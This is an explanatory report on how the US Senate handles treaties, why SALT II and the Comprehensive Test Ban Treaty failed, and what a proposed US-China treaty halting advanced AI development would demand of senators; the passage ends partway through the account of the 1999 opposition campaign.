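# Failed arms control treaties in the US Senate and the prospects of an AI treaty with China

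## How does a treaty get through the US Senate, and what would an AI halt treaty ask of it?

Under the United States Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When all 100 senators vote, that means 67, so 34 can defeat a treaty. The two-thirds rule has contributed to some well-known failures. Neither SALT II, a 1979 agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear forces, nor the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has ever come to a vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear test explosions.

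An AI halt treaty would need the same two-thirds vote. It would be a binding agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop AI development that could lead to superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a detailed draft of such a treaty in November 2025. Presidents now conclude executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). The subject here is agreements that go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote.

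### From negotiation to ratification

The executive branch negotiates a treaty and signs the finished text, but the framers of the Constitution probably wanted senators involved earlier. Historical practice suggests that they meant "advice" and "consent" as separate steps, with the president consulting the Senate during the talks and asking for its approval at the end, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022). George Washington tried this in August 1789, when he went to the Senate chamber to ask about a pending treaty. The Senate's reference page *Treaties* recounts that he became frustrated when the senators sent it to a committee for further discussion. Presidents soon stopped formally asking for advice during negotiations.

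After a treaty is signed, the president sends it to the Senate, sometimes with proposed conditions, and the Senate refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee holds hearings, where officials and outside experts testify, and may then vote to report the treaty to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation. It can also decline to act. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a procedural guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that the treaty does not then automatically go back to the president.

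On the floor, the Senate formally considers two texts, the treaty itself and the resolution of ratification. Senators can amend the treaty by simple majority, but the president cannot then ratify it without reopening negotiations and getting the other parties to agree to the changes. The Senate frequently skips this stage by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects, and goes straight to the resolution, which is what senators vote on and attach conditions to.

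Conditions differ in what they do:

- A reservation changes what the United States owes under a treaty while leaving its words alone. When the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved a right to use them where this would minimize civilian casualties.
- An understanding fixes how the United States reads a term. For a convention on nuclear terrorism, the Senate specified that "armed conflict" does not cover riots and isolated acts of violence.
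- A declaration states the Senate's opinion on policy, or settles whether the treaty has effect in American courts without further legislation.
- Other conditions are mostly instructions to the president, for example to certify a fact to the Senate, write reports or consult particular committees.

The Senate first attached a condition to its consent in 1795, when it insisted on suspending part of an article on West Indies trade in the Jay Treaty with Great Britain. Attaching a condition takes only a simple majority. A treaty's supporters can use one to win over doubtful senators without renegotiating the treaty. Opponents who have 51 votes but fear that the treaty will pass can add a reservation that the other side will never accept.

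The damage such a reservation does depends on the kind of treaty. Under most multilateral treaties, another country can object to a reservation and the treaty still takes effect between the two, without the provisions in question. But according to the Congressional Research Service, if it is essential that each party carry out the whole treaty, international law requires all of them to accept the reservation. A mutual halt to AI development looks like this second kind of treaty, since neither side would stop while the other kept an exemption.

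Senators can debate a treaty at length unless the Senate invokes cloture, its procedure for closing debate, which takes 60 votes. A treaty with 67 supporters can get those votes, so a filibuster mainly delays it. A successful final vote allows the president to ratify the treaty but does not itself ratify it. A president who dislikes the Senate's conditions can still decline. One who accepts them signs an instrument of ratification, which generally includes the conditions, and the United States exchanges it with its treaty partner or deposits it with a body that the treaty names.

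### Counting to two-thirds

For the Senate to approve a treaty, the yes votes must be at least double the no votes. The Constitution refers to senators "present", but in practice the Senate counts only those who vote yes or no, so each senator who is absent or answers "present" lowers the number of yes votes needed.

| Senators voting | Yes votes needed | No votes that defeat the treaty |
|---|---|---|
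| 100 | 67 | 34 |
| 99 | 66 | 34 |
| 96 | 64 | 33 |

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, because two-thirds of 100 is 66.7. If 99 vote, it needs 66, as the test ban treaty did in 1999, when it got 48. In either case, 34 votes against are enough to block the treaty.

Absences matter a good deal. Suppose that 64 senators favor a treaty and 36 oppose it. If everyone votes, it fails by three votes. If four of the opponents stay away, it passes by 64 to 32. An opponent's absence therefore helps a treaty as much as two additional votes in favor. Senators who expect to miss a vote sometimes "pair" with colleagues on the other side so that their absences cancel out. On treaties, a pair consists of two senators in favor and one against, according to the *Treaties* chapter of Riddick's Senate Procedure, the Senate's official manual.

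Supporters of a controversial treaty cannot count on absences to lower the number of votes they need, so they usually try to win over the pivotal senator, who is the 67th when all 100 are ranked from most to least willing to approve. That senator normally belongs to the party more opposed to the treaty. After the 2024 elections, the Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members of the Democratic caucus, so a treaty would have needed 14 votes from the Democratic caucus even if every Republican supported it, or 20 Republican votes if the whole Democratic caucus did.

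Most treaties never face this difficulty. By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. Many are so routine that senators handle them in batches. In 1973 they agreed to count a single roll call as separate votes on six treaties. But the figure of 21 understates how often treaties fail, because it excludes those the Senate never acted on.

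### Who can stop a treaty before any vote

Three people can each keep a treaty from a vote. The president can decline to send it to the Senate, or can ask for it back later. The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee sets its agenda and can leave a treaty off it. Senators can propose a discharge resolution to remove the treaty from the committee, but that means publicly overruling a senior colleague. The majority leader runs the floor schedule and makes the request or motion that brings a treaty up. A leader has little reason to spend days of debate on a treaty if an advance count of votes shows it well short of 67.

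Obstruction of this kind can hold up a treaty for a very long time without defeating it. Unlike a bill, which dies when a two-year Congress ends, a treaty stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which has to report it again in the next Congress. Old treaties pile up as a result. The Senate cleared out many of them in 1937, 1947 and 1952, including some that had been waiting since 1910.

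The Senate can vote again on a treaty it has rejected. After senators voted down the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, the Senate held that it did not yet have to return the treaty to the president, according to the precedents in Riddick's Senate Procedure. Senators voted again the following March and sent the treaty back only after it failed a second time.

### What the MIRI draft contains

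The November 2025 text has fifteen articles. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it as an illustration for negotiators to rework, with a commentary that links most of the provisions to older arms control agreements. They expect that in practice the contents would be split among several agreements. If these were all treaties, each would need its own two-thirds vote in the Senate.

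The central provision limits training, the computation that produces an AI model from data. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of additional training.

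These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve.

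Controlling chips makes the limit checkable, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized processors, which are hard to hide. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cutoff is set there because 16 H100s, at a realistic rate of use, perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted purposes, such as running existing models. A new international technical body would coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory onward, and inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips were doing.

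A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft relies on an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. It therefore also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. If the technical body classed such research as banned, governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Applied work in fields such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor the employment of people who used to work in restricted fields, and place auditors in selected organizations.

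An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern all this by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 that would decide most questions by majority. Its members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The difference would matter in the Senate because only on the larger council could the United States lose a vote about its own data centers.

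### What a senator would have to defend at home

Scher and colleagues concede much of the opposition's case. They write that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and some of the new powers could serve authoritarian ends. They argue that a race to superintelligence is worse in every way that matters, but a senator would first have to persuade voters of that.

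The most obvious difficulty is the Chinese presence on American soil. Chinese inspectors in American data centers could withhold approval from American companies, and Chinese officials would question American scientists. The draft does allow less physical access at sites sensitive for national security, with more reliance on technical monitoring. It also gives chip sales between member countries a presumption of approval. A senator who has spent years supporting limits on chip exports to China might find that provision harder to explain than the inspectors.

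If one country suspects a hidden site in another, it can ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and a maximum of 20 such inspections a year in any one country. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and an informed opponent of the treaty would quickly notice that this lets China veto inspections in China, just as the United States could veto them at home. To address this, the draft has each government also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, which helps only as far as senators trust those services to find a hidden data center. Under the companion text, a majority of the 15 members could order an inspection, so neither country could block one on its own territory by itself.

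Some provisions raise questions under the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that forced consolidation of chips might proceed on that basis, at public expense. A ban on publishing research raises a free speech question. The nearest precedent is the secrecy that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposes on nuclear weapons information, even when private citizens produce it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that secrecy is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, after a magazine set out to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. The draft also obliges each country to pass whatever laws it needs to punish banned research. In the United States, those laws would have to pass the House of Representatives, which does not vote on treaties.

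The draft also authorizes the use of force. If credible evidence shows that any country, member or not, is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, members may take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. Members also promise not to retaliate against such actions if they are measured. On a plain reading, an American senator would be voting to accept, in some circumstances, a Chinese strike on an American data center without reprisal. The Executive Council would review each action afterward, but it works by consensus, so the country that struck could presumably block a finding against itself.

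Senators who guard the Senate's powers would notice the agreement's terms for amendment and withdrawal. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, so a president and the Chinese government could rewrite the agreement, and the text doesn't require them to send the new version back to the Senate. The agreement has no end date, and the halt might last for decades. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

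The Senate could fix some of these problems, but not all, with conditions. A condition requiring the president to submit every amendment for a new two-thirds vote would bind only the United States, so China might have no reason to object. A reservation that exempted military data centers from monitoring, or rejected the promise not to retaliate, would change the terms of the treaty and need China's agreement.

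## Why did the SALT II treaty never get a vote?

President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in November. On January 3, 1980, days after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked Majority Leader Robert Byrd to delay the floor debate, and the Senate never took the treaty up again. People in Washington had been counting votes since the spring of 1979, and the counts they reported fell short of the 67 needed to approve the treaty, though the invasion is the usual explanation for why it never got a vote.

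### What the treaty limited

SALT II put equal ceilings on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces through 1985. Each could keep 2,250 strategic launchers, meaning intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and long-range bombers. No more than 1,320 of these could carry multiple warheads. The treaty also capped launchers for the heaviest modern ICBMs at 308, all of them Soviet, and allowed each side one new type of ICBM. A shorter-term protocol restricted mobile ICBMs and long-range cruise missiles launched from land or sea.

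The ceilings required little of the United States, which had about 2,240 launchers, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250, probably aging missiles from the early 1960s. Defense Secretary Harold Brown argued that the treaty would still save $30 billion over a decade, because without it each side would build extra weapons as a hedge against the other. Carter relied heavily on warnings about the harm of rejecting the treaty. In remarks from May 1979 reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he predicted that rejection would shake the NATO allies and wreck his efforts to keep countries such as India and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons.

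The treaty disappointed senators who wanted disarmament. George McGovern, a liberal Democrat, said he could vote for it only if the Senate also demanded real cuts in the next treaty, and in November the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously adopted a declaration to that effect. Carter therefore had to keep the support of liberal senators while seeking conservative votes.

### A campaign that began short of votes

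Democrats held 58 seats in 1979, so Carter needed at least nine votes from outside his party even if every Democrat supported him. He had a warning that many would not in early 1977, when the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke, whom critics thought too soft on Moscow, as chief SALT negotiator by only 58 votes to 40. Platt (1982) points out in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that the 40 votes against Warnke were six more than the number needed to defeat a treaty.

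Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, made the earliest detailed head count in the spring of 1979, shortly before the negotiations ended. Time reported that he found 40 senators strongly in favor, ten leaning in favor, 20 undecided, ten likely to vote no and 20 firmly opposed. If all the leaning senators voted as expected, the treaty's supporters needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators, while its opponents needed four. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat who had doubts about the treaty, thought that 30 or 35 senators were undecided.

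Some senators had also just suffered politically for an earlier treaty vote. In the spring of 1978, the Senate approved two treaties handing the Panama Canal to Panama, each by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary. Many voters hated the treaties. Byrd supported both the Panama treaties and SALT II against strong opposition at home in West Virginia, according to Jody Brumage of the Byrd Center, which holds Byrd's papers.

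Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, voted for the Panama treaties and then, in his 1978 reelection campaign in Tennessee, faced a Democrat who accused him of helping to give the canal away. Carter campaigned for the Democrat, even though the treaties were his own. Platt thinks that Baker could have influenced eight to ten moderate Republicans, about the number Carter needed for SALT II. In the spring of 1979 Baker offered to mediate between the White House and skeptical senators, but the administration turned him down. Platt concedes that the administration may not have been able to win Baker over anyway, since he was about to run for president and had already cast one unpopular vote for a Carter treaty.

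The White House learned from the Senate fight over the Panama Canal treaties. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a study by an Air Force colonel who favored SALT II, reports that the White House consulted senators earlier, brought in experts to brief them, and stopped pressing for early commitments. The last change may help explain why so many senators remained undecided.

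### The opponents and their arguments

The best-known opposition group was the Committee on the Present Danger, a private lobby formed in 1976. It argued, according to EBSCO's *SALT II Is Signed*, that any concession on nuclear weapons would leave the United States at a disadvantage. One of its leaders was Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who had served on the American SALT delegation. In the Senate, the central figure was Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on arms control. Cranston told Time that if Jackson supported the treaty "there would be no contest." Carter's officials courted Jackson for most of 1977 and included some of his ideas in their first proposal to Moscow that March. The Soviets rejected it outright, and critics then measured every later American position against it.

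Retired officers gave the campaign against the treaty military authority. Two months before the negotiators finished, a group of them published a 62-page report calling the treaty an "act of phased surrender," according to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*. The retired officer most useful to the opposition was Edward Rowny, a lieutenant general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation at Jackson's urging. He publicly opposed the treaty when he retired, and testified repeatedly to the Armed Services Committee. When Jesse Helms, a Republican opponent, complained that administration officials were dominating the Foreign Relations Committee's sessions, the committee seated Rowny at the witness table as a consultant to the minority.

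The treaty's opponents made their main strategic argument about heavy missiles. SALT II counted launchers, but a bigger missile can carry more warheads. The largest Soviet ICBM, the SS-18, could carry ten, so 308 of them could deliver 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each of the 1,054 American ICBM launchers. Nitze and others feared that the Soviet Union could use part of its force to destroy most American land-based missiles and keep the rest in reserve to deter retaliation. They also feared that the threat alone might let Moscow bully the United States in a crisis.

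This was a real problem, but the treaty had not created it. The Soviets could have built more heavy missiles without a treaty, and the treaty still allowed the United States to build the MX, a new ICBM meant to be harder to destroy. American submarines would also have survived such an attack. But the treaty accepted the imbalance in writing, without allowing the United States any heavy missiles in return.

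The Soviet Backfire bomber mattered much less militarily but caused nearly as much trouble. It could reach the United States on a one-way flight or with refueling, but the treaty did not count it as a strategic weapon. American officials had conceded this because most Backfires served in units aimed at Europe or at shipping, and because Moscow would have demanded limits on American aircraft in Europe in exchange. At Vienna, Brezhnev gave Carter a separate statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range or raise its rate of production. When Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the rate was 30 a year, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, but Brezhnev confirmed it the next day.

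Senators disliked the result because the Backfire bomber already had the range that Brezhnev promised not to give it, and the copy of his promise attached to the treaty was in English with no Soviet signature. Croker found that senators looking for a way to explain a no vote seized on the bomber because voters could understand it. That mattered a good deal in a year when most Americans did not know which countries were in the arms talks, according to a CBS/New York Times poll that Platt cites. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who supported the treaty, wondered whether a 31st or 32nd bomber built in a year would be grounds for pulling out, and knew he would have to explain the issue to voters at home.

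Even some senators who wanted to vote for the treaty doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. The United States checked Soviet missiles partly by intercepting the data they radioed to the ground during test flights, and the CIA had just lost its listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there. Glenn had asked the administration in November 1977 for a simple chart showing how well it could monitor each type of weapon. A mid-level official gave him one in June 1978, without the endorsement of the president or the Joint Chiefs. In committee, Glenn proposed that the Soviet Union agree not to impede American monitoring of test data, and that it announce in advance any intercontinental missile tests within its own borders. Both proposals would have needed Soviet consent, and both failed, the second by ten votes to five.

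The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had access to the secret evidence, reached conclusions that both supporters and opponents of the treaty could cite. It expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity in the treaty and continue nearly all their existing concealment. But it also found that the treaty improved American monitoring of the forces it limited, and that without it the Soviets would be free to hide more, according to the White House's October 5 statement, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). Platt writes that many senators found the committee's generally favorable judgment persuasive, but Glenn did not.

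### Defense spending as the price of votes

The treaty's terms were not the main issue for several senators whose votes could decide whether it got the 67 it needed. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, was influential on defense, and colleagues regarded him as neutral on the treaty. He thought SALT II had worse problems than the Backfire bomber, and he would oppose it unless the administration showed its commitment to a stronger military by raising defense spending about 5 percent a year for five years.

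This was an awkward demand for Carter, who had campaigned in 1976 on cutting the military budget by $5 billion to $7 billion. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996) explains that he had wanted arms control partly to free money for domestic programs. In office he had canceled the B-1 bomber and shelved the neutron bomb, which made him look weak to the senators he now needed. By the fall of 1979 he was offering new weapons to win support for the treaty. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reported that Byrd endorsed SALT II in October only after Carter assured him in writing that he would press ahead with the MX and cruise missiles.

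Each such promise risked losing votes on the other side. McGovern complained on October 31 that the country was ending up with both a SALT treaty and arms escalation. The bargaining also took time. In December the Armed Services Committee wanted a week or so to study five-year projections of military spending before the treaty went to the floor.

### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

At the end of August 1979, news broke that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 troops in Cuba. The unit had probably been there since before Carter took office, and even hard-line critics of Moscow conceded that it posed no military threat to the United States. Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, nevertheless declared that there was "no likelihood whatever" of the Senate approving SALT II until the troops left. A few days later Russell Long, a moderate Democrat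 from Louisiana, said he would vote against the treaty because he saw the brigade as evidence of Soviet bad faith. Several undecided senators said they would find it hard to vote yes unless the matter was settled.

Church was responsible for steering the treaty through the committee, and he had publicly tied it to the withdrawal of the troops, a demand Moscow was unlikely to meet. The troops stayed, and on October 1 Carter announced countermeasures. Church looked for a way to retreat from his demand. By October 12 he was planning a reservation that would keep the treaty from taking effect until the president certified that the troops would not engage in combat roles, according to *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T* (1979), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The same report described the administration as still short of a two-thirds majority.

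The brigade affair took up September. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980) lists no hearing on the treaty between August 2 and October 9, though it does list a closed session about the brigade on September 10. The Senate was in recess for part of August, but September should have been a working month. In July, NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. fight starts* had predicted a Senate vote, perhaps in November, but the Foreign Relations Committee did not begin working through amendments until October 15.

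### Two committees, then Afghanistan

Supporters controlled the Foreign Relations Committee. Eight of its 15 members, six Democrats and two Republicans, had agreed to vote down any "killer" amendment, one that would force the United States to reopen the talks. The committee sorted proposed conditions by what they required of Moscow: nothing, formal notice, or explicit agreement. It adopted one that required agreement, a reservation making Brezhnev's statement on the Backfire bomber legally binding, but rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic launcher. It then approved the treaty by nine votes to six, according to *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which lobbied for deeper nuclear cuts. The same proportions in the full Senate would have given the treaty 60 votes.

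The committee issued its report on November 19, but by then Iranian students had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran, and the Senate was behind on a tax bill. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported on December 2 that both sides now expected the debate to begin in January at the earliest and thought the delay would help the opponents. Byrd had hoped to keep the treaty away from the 1980 presidential primaries, but Baker was already running for president as an opponent of the treaty.

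The Armed Services Committee had no formal role in approving treaties and had not originally planned a report, but it had held 17 days of hearings on the treaty's military implications. In December, a majority voted ten to none to publish its conclusions. Seven members, including Nunn and Levin, answered "present" because they thought a report would intrude on the Foreign Relations Committee's work. The draft that circulated in the Senate called Brezhnev's assurance on the Backfire false and opposed even making it binding, arguing that this would mislead the public into thinking the problem was solved. As Rowny remembers it, the report said that more than a dozen serious errors had to be corrected before its backers would vote for the treaty.

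No senator sat on both committees, so 16 of their 32 members had voted either against the treaty or for a hostile report on it. That was nearly half the 34 votes needed to block the treaty if all senators voted. A few of the 16 might have voted for it in the end. Glenn, for example, had said in October that he hoped improvements in monitoring would allow him to vote yes.

Carter had not given up on the treaty. On December 17 he replied to 19 senators who had written to him with concerns about its terms, the military balance and Soviet behavior. In his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979), he proposed early meetings and still spoke of "prompt ratification." The group consisted of eight Democrats, including Nunn and Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, and 11 Republicans, including John Danforth, John Heinz and John Warner.

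Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December, and on January 3 Carter asked Byrd to delay consideration of the treaty. Carter left it with the Senate and said he wanted it back on the calendar once Congress had dealt with the crisis. According to the *Memorandum From Roger Molander, James Thomson, and Fritz Ermath* (1980), written in June by three National Security Council staff members, officials consistently attributed the delay to a loss of support at home rather than presenting it as a punishment for Moscow. The three saw no chance of a push for ratification before the November election and warned that the political climate might be even worse afterward. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the treaty, won that election, but both countries broadly observed its limits for several more years.

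### A flawed treaty, or Soviet conduct?

Platt distinguishes two explanations for the failure. The first, which he finds in the work of Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, is that the treaty was fatally flawed and the Senate was right to withhold consent. The second is that the treaty was sound and would have passed if the Soviet Union had behaved better. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, meant something like this when he said SALT was buried in the sands of the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia where the Soviets and Cubans had intervened in 1977 and 1978.

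Head counts of senators are the best available test of the second explanation. If the treaty was about to pass when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, counts taken before the invasion should have found about 67 votes for it.

| When | Whose estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1979 | Cranston, in Time | 40 for, 10 leaning for, 20 undecided, 10 leaning against, 20 against |
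| Spring 1979 | Glenn, in Time | 30 to 35 undecided |
| October 12, 1979 | Reuters, in The Press | Short of two-thirds |
| October 26, 1979 | A Senate source, in Guidry | "Too close to call" |
| December 1979 | FAS | About 53 votes sought against amendments; treaty "will likely pass" |
| Late 1979, recalled later | Rowny | About 55 for |

Nobody in the table claims to have found the 67 votes needed. Rowny's figure needs some caution because he was an opponent speaking in an interview years later, and he gives the number of votes required as 66. But his figure is plausible, since it is just above the 50 senators whom Cranston, a supporter, counted as favorable or leaning that way, and just below the 60 percent that the treaty won in a friendly committee. Rowny adds that the treaty had been "dead in the water for several months" before the invasion.

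Croker goes further, writing that shortly after the committee reported the treaty in November, Carter asked the Senate leadership to move it to the bottom of the calendar because it lacked the votes, not because of Cuba or Afghanistan. He does not say how he knew this, and his timing is hard to reconcile with Carter's letter of December 17. His claim about the votes fits the other evidence better than his account of the request does.

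The best evidence on the other side is the FAS forecast. FAS expected the administration to line up about 53 senators to defeat amendments by simple majority and then, if it lacked two-thirds, to win the remaining votes by accepting a few changes that Moscow had quietly approved in advance. The plan was reasonable, and the 19 senators who wrote to Carter look like the ones it would have had to win over. If Rowny was right about the 55, and none of the 19 was already among them, the treaty needed 12 of the 19 to reach two-thirds. But after some eight months of speeches, briefings and promises of new missiles, about as many senators were still holding out as had been in Cranston's undecided group in the spring.

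Opinion polls are also evidence against putting most of the blame on Afghanistan, or even on Cuba. Platt reports surveys by NBC News and the Associated Press in which support for the treaty fell from 72 percent in April 1979 to 50 percent in July and 43 percent in September. Most of that drop came before the public had heard of the brigade in Cuba, while people were first learning what the treaty said. But Soviet interventions in Africa had already soured many Americans on dealing with Moscow, so the polls cannot fully separate dislike of the treaty from distrust of the Soviet Union.

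The counts also don't show that the treaty failed because of its terms. Nunn wanted a larger defense budget, Byrd wanted assurances about American missiles, and Long changed his mind over Cuba. All three might have voted for much the same text in better circumstances. Platt argues that Carter mismanaged the politics and, above all, took too long. He quotes Brzezinski's guess that the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty 8 to 12 months earlier. No head count from 1978 exists to test that guess. The same Senate had cast 40 votes against Warnke and 68 for the Panama treaties, so an earlier vote could have gone either way.

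Judging by the counts, the treaty was probably about a dozen votes short when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The invasion ended the effort to win those votes, so senators who had not declared a position never had to.

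## Why did the Senate reject the nuclear test ban in 1999?

Unlike SALT II, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty came to a vote. On October 13, 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, so it did not win even a simple majority, let alone the two-thirds it needed. The Senate had not voted down a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Democrats had spent the summer demanding action on the treaty, unaware that a few Republicans had been quietly collecting votes against it since the spring and already had more than the 34 needed to block it.

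### What the treaty forbids

Each country that joins the treaty gives up nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion," and must prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. The words "any other" rule out supposedly peaceful explosions, which China sought to exempt for much of the negotiations. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so in practice the new one added a ban on underground tests.

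The treaty bans nuclear explosions but allows most other weapons work. The American government's analysis of the text, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, lists permitted activities such as computer modeling, laser fusion experiments and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Countries may also design and build new weapons and prepare a test site, as long as they don't set off a nuclear explosion.

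To catch violations, the treaty sets up a worldwide network of 321 stations that monitor for seismic waves, sound waves in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles. A country that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection. The treaty has no end date, though a country can withdraw if it decides its "supreme national interests" require it. It takes effect only after 44 countries with nuclear capabilities have all ratified it, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as not in force.

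### Two years in committee

President Bill Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, the first national leader to do so, and sent it to the Senate a year later. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman was now Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who had fought SALT II. In January 1998 Helms told Clinton that the committee would not consider the treaty until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements: the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of changes to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Clinton did not intend to send the Kyoto Protocol to a hostile Senate.

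Helms's committee held no hearing on the test ban for two years. Clinton later complained that the treaty's opponents had refused to hold a single hearing. That was slightly unfair to the Senate as a whole, because a subcommittee of the Governmental Affairs Committee took testimony on the treaty in March 1998, as the U.S. Senate's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* records.

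The administration did little to break the deadlock. Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, wrote in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999) that Clinton never appointed anyone to run the campaign for ratification, although he had done so for the expansion of NATO. Officials hoped that Russia's parliament would approve START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, because they could then send Helms the ABM changes he wanted, but it did not approve the treaty in time. Clinton's impeachment trial and the war over Kosovo then took up the first half of 1999.

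On July 20, 1999, all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings and a timely vote. Two Republicans, Arlen Specter and James Jeffords, made a similar request. In a reply to Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, Helms suggested that he write to the president to ask for the two missing agreements. On September 8, Dorgan threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the treaty's opponents allowed a debate.

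Democrats had reason to think the issue favored them. In a June 1999 poll that Kimball cites, 82 percent of Americans, including 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty.

### The opposition's count

The campaign against the treaty began in April 1999, when Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, learned that the administration was planning an international conference on the treaty for the fall. He expected the White House to use the conference to start a big push for ratification. The fullest account of what he did next is the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, which the journalist Matthew Rees wrote the week after the vote. Rees quotes mostly Republicans, who were proud of their lobbying, but Kimball, who supported the treaty, describes the same lobbying.

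Kyl recruited Paul Coverdell, a Georgia Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. In May they met Helms and Majority Leader Trent Lott, who both supported killing the treaty or keeping it in committee. Kyl and Coverdell then canvassed their colleagues, and within a month they found that as many as 30 Republicans were already opposed. They also learned that 16 of the 17 Republicans facing reelection in 2000 would be happy to see the Senate defeat the treaty in 1999, so that it would not come up during their campaigns. When Lott heard this, he said for the first time that he might be willing to schedule a vote.

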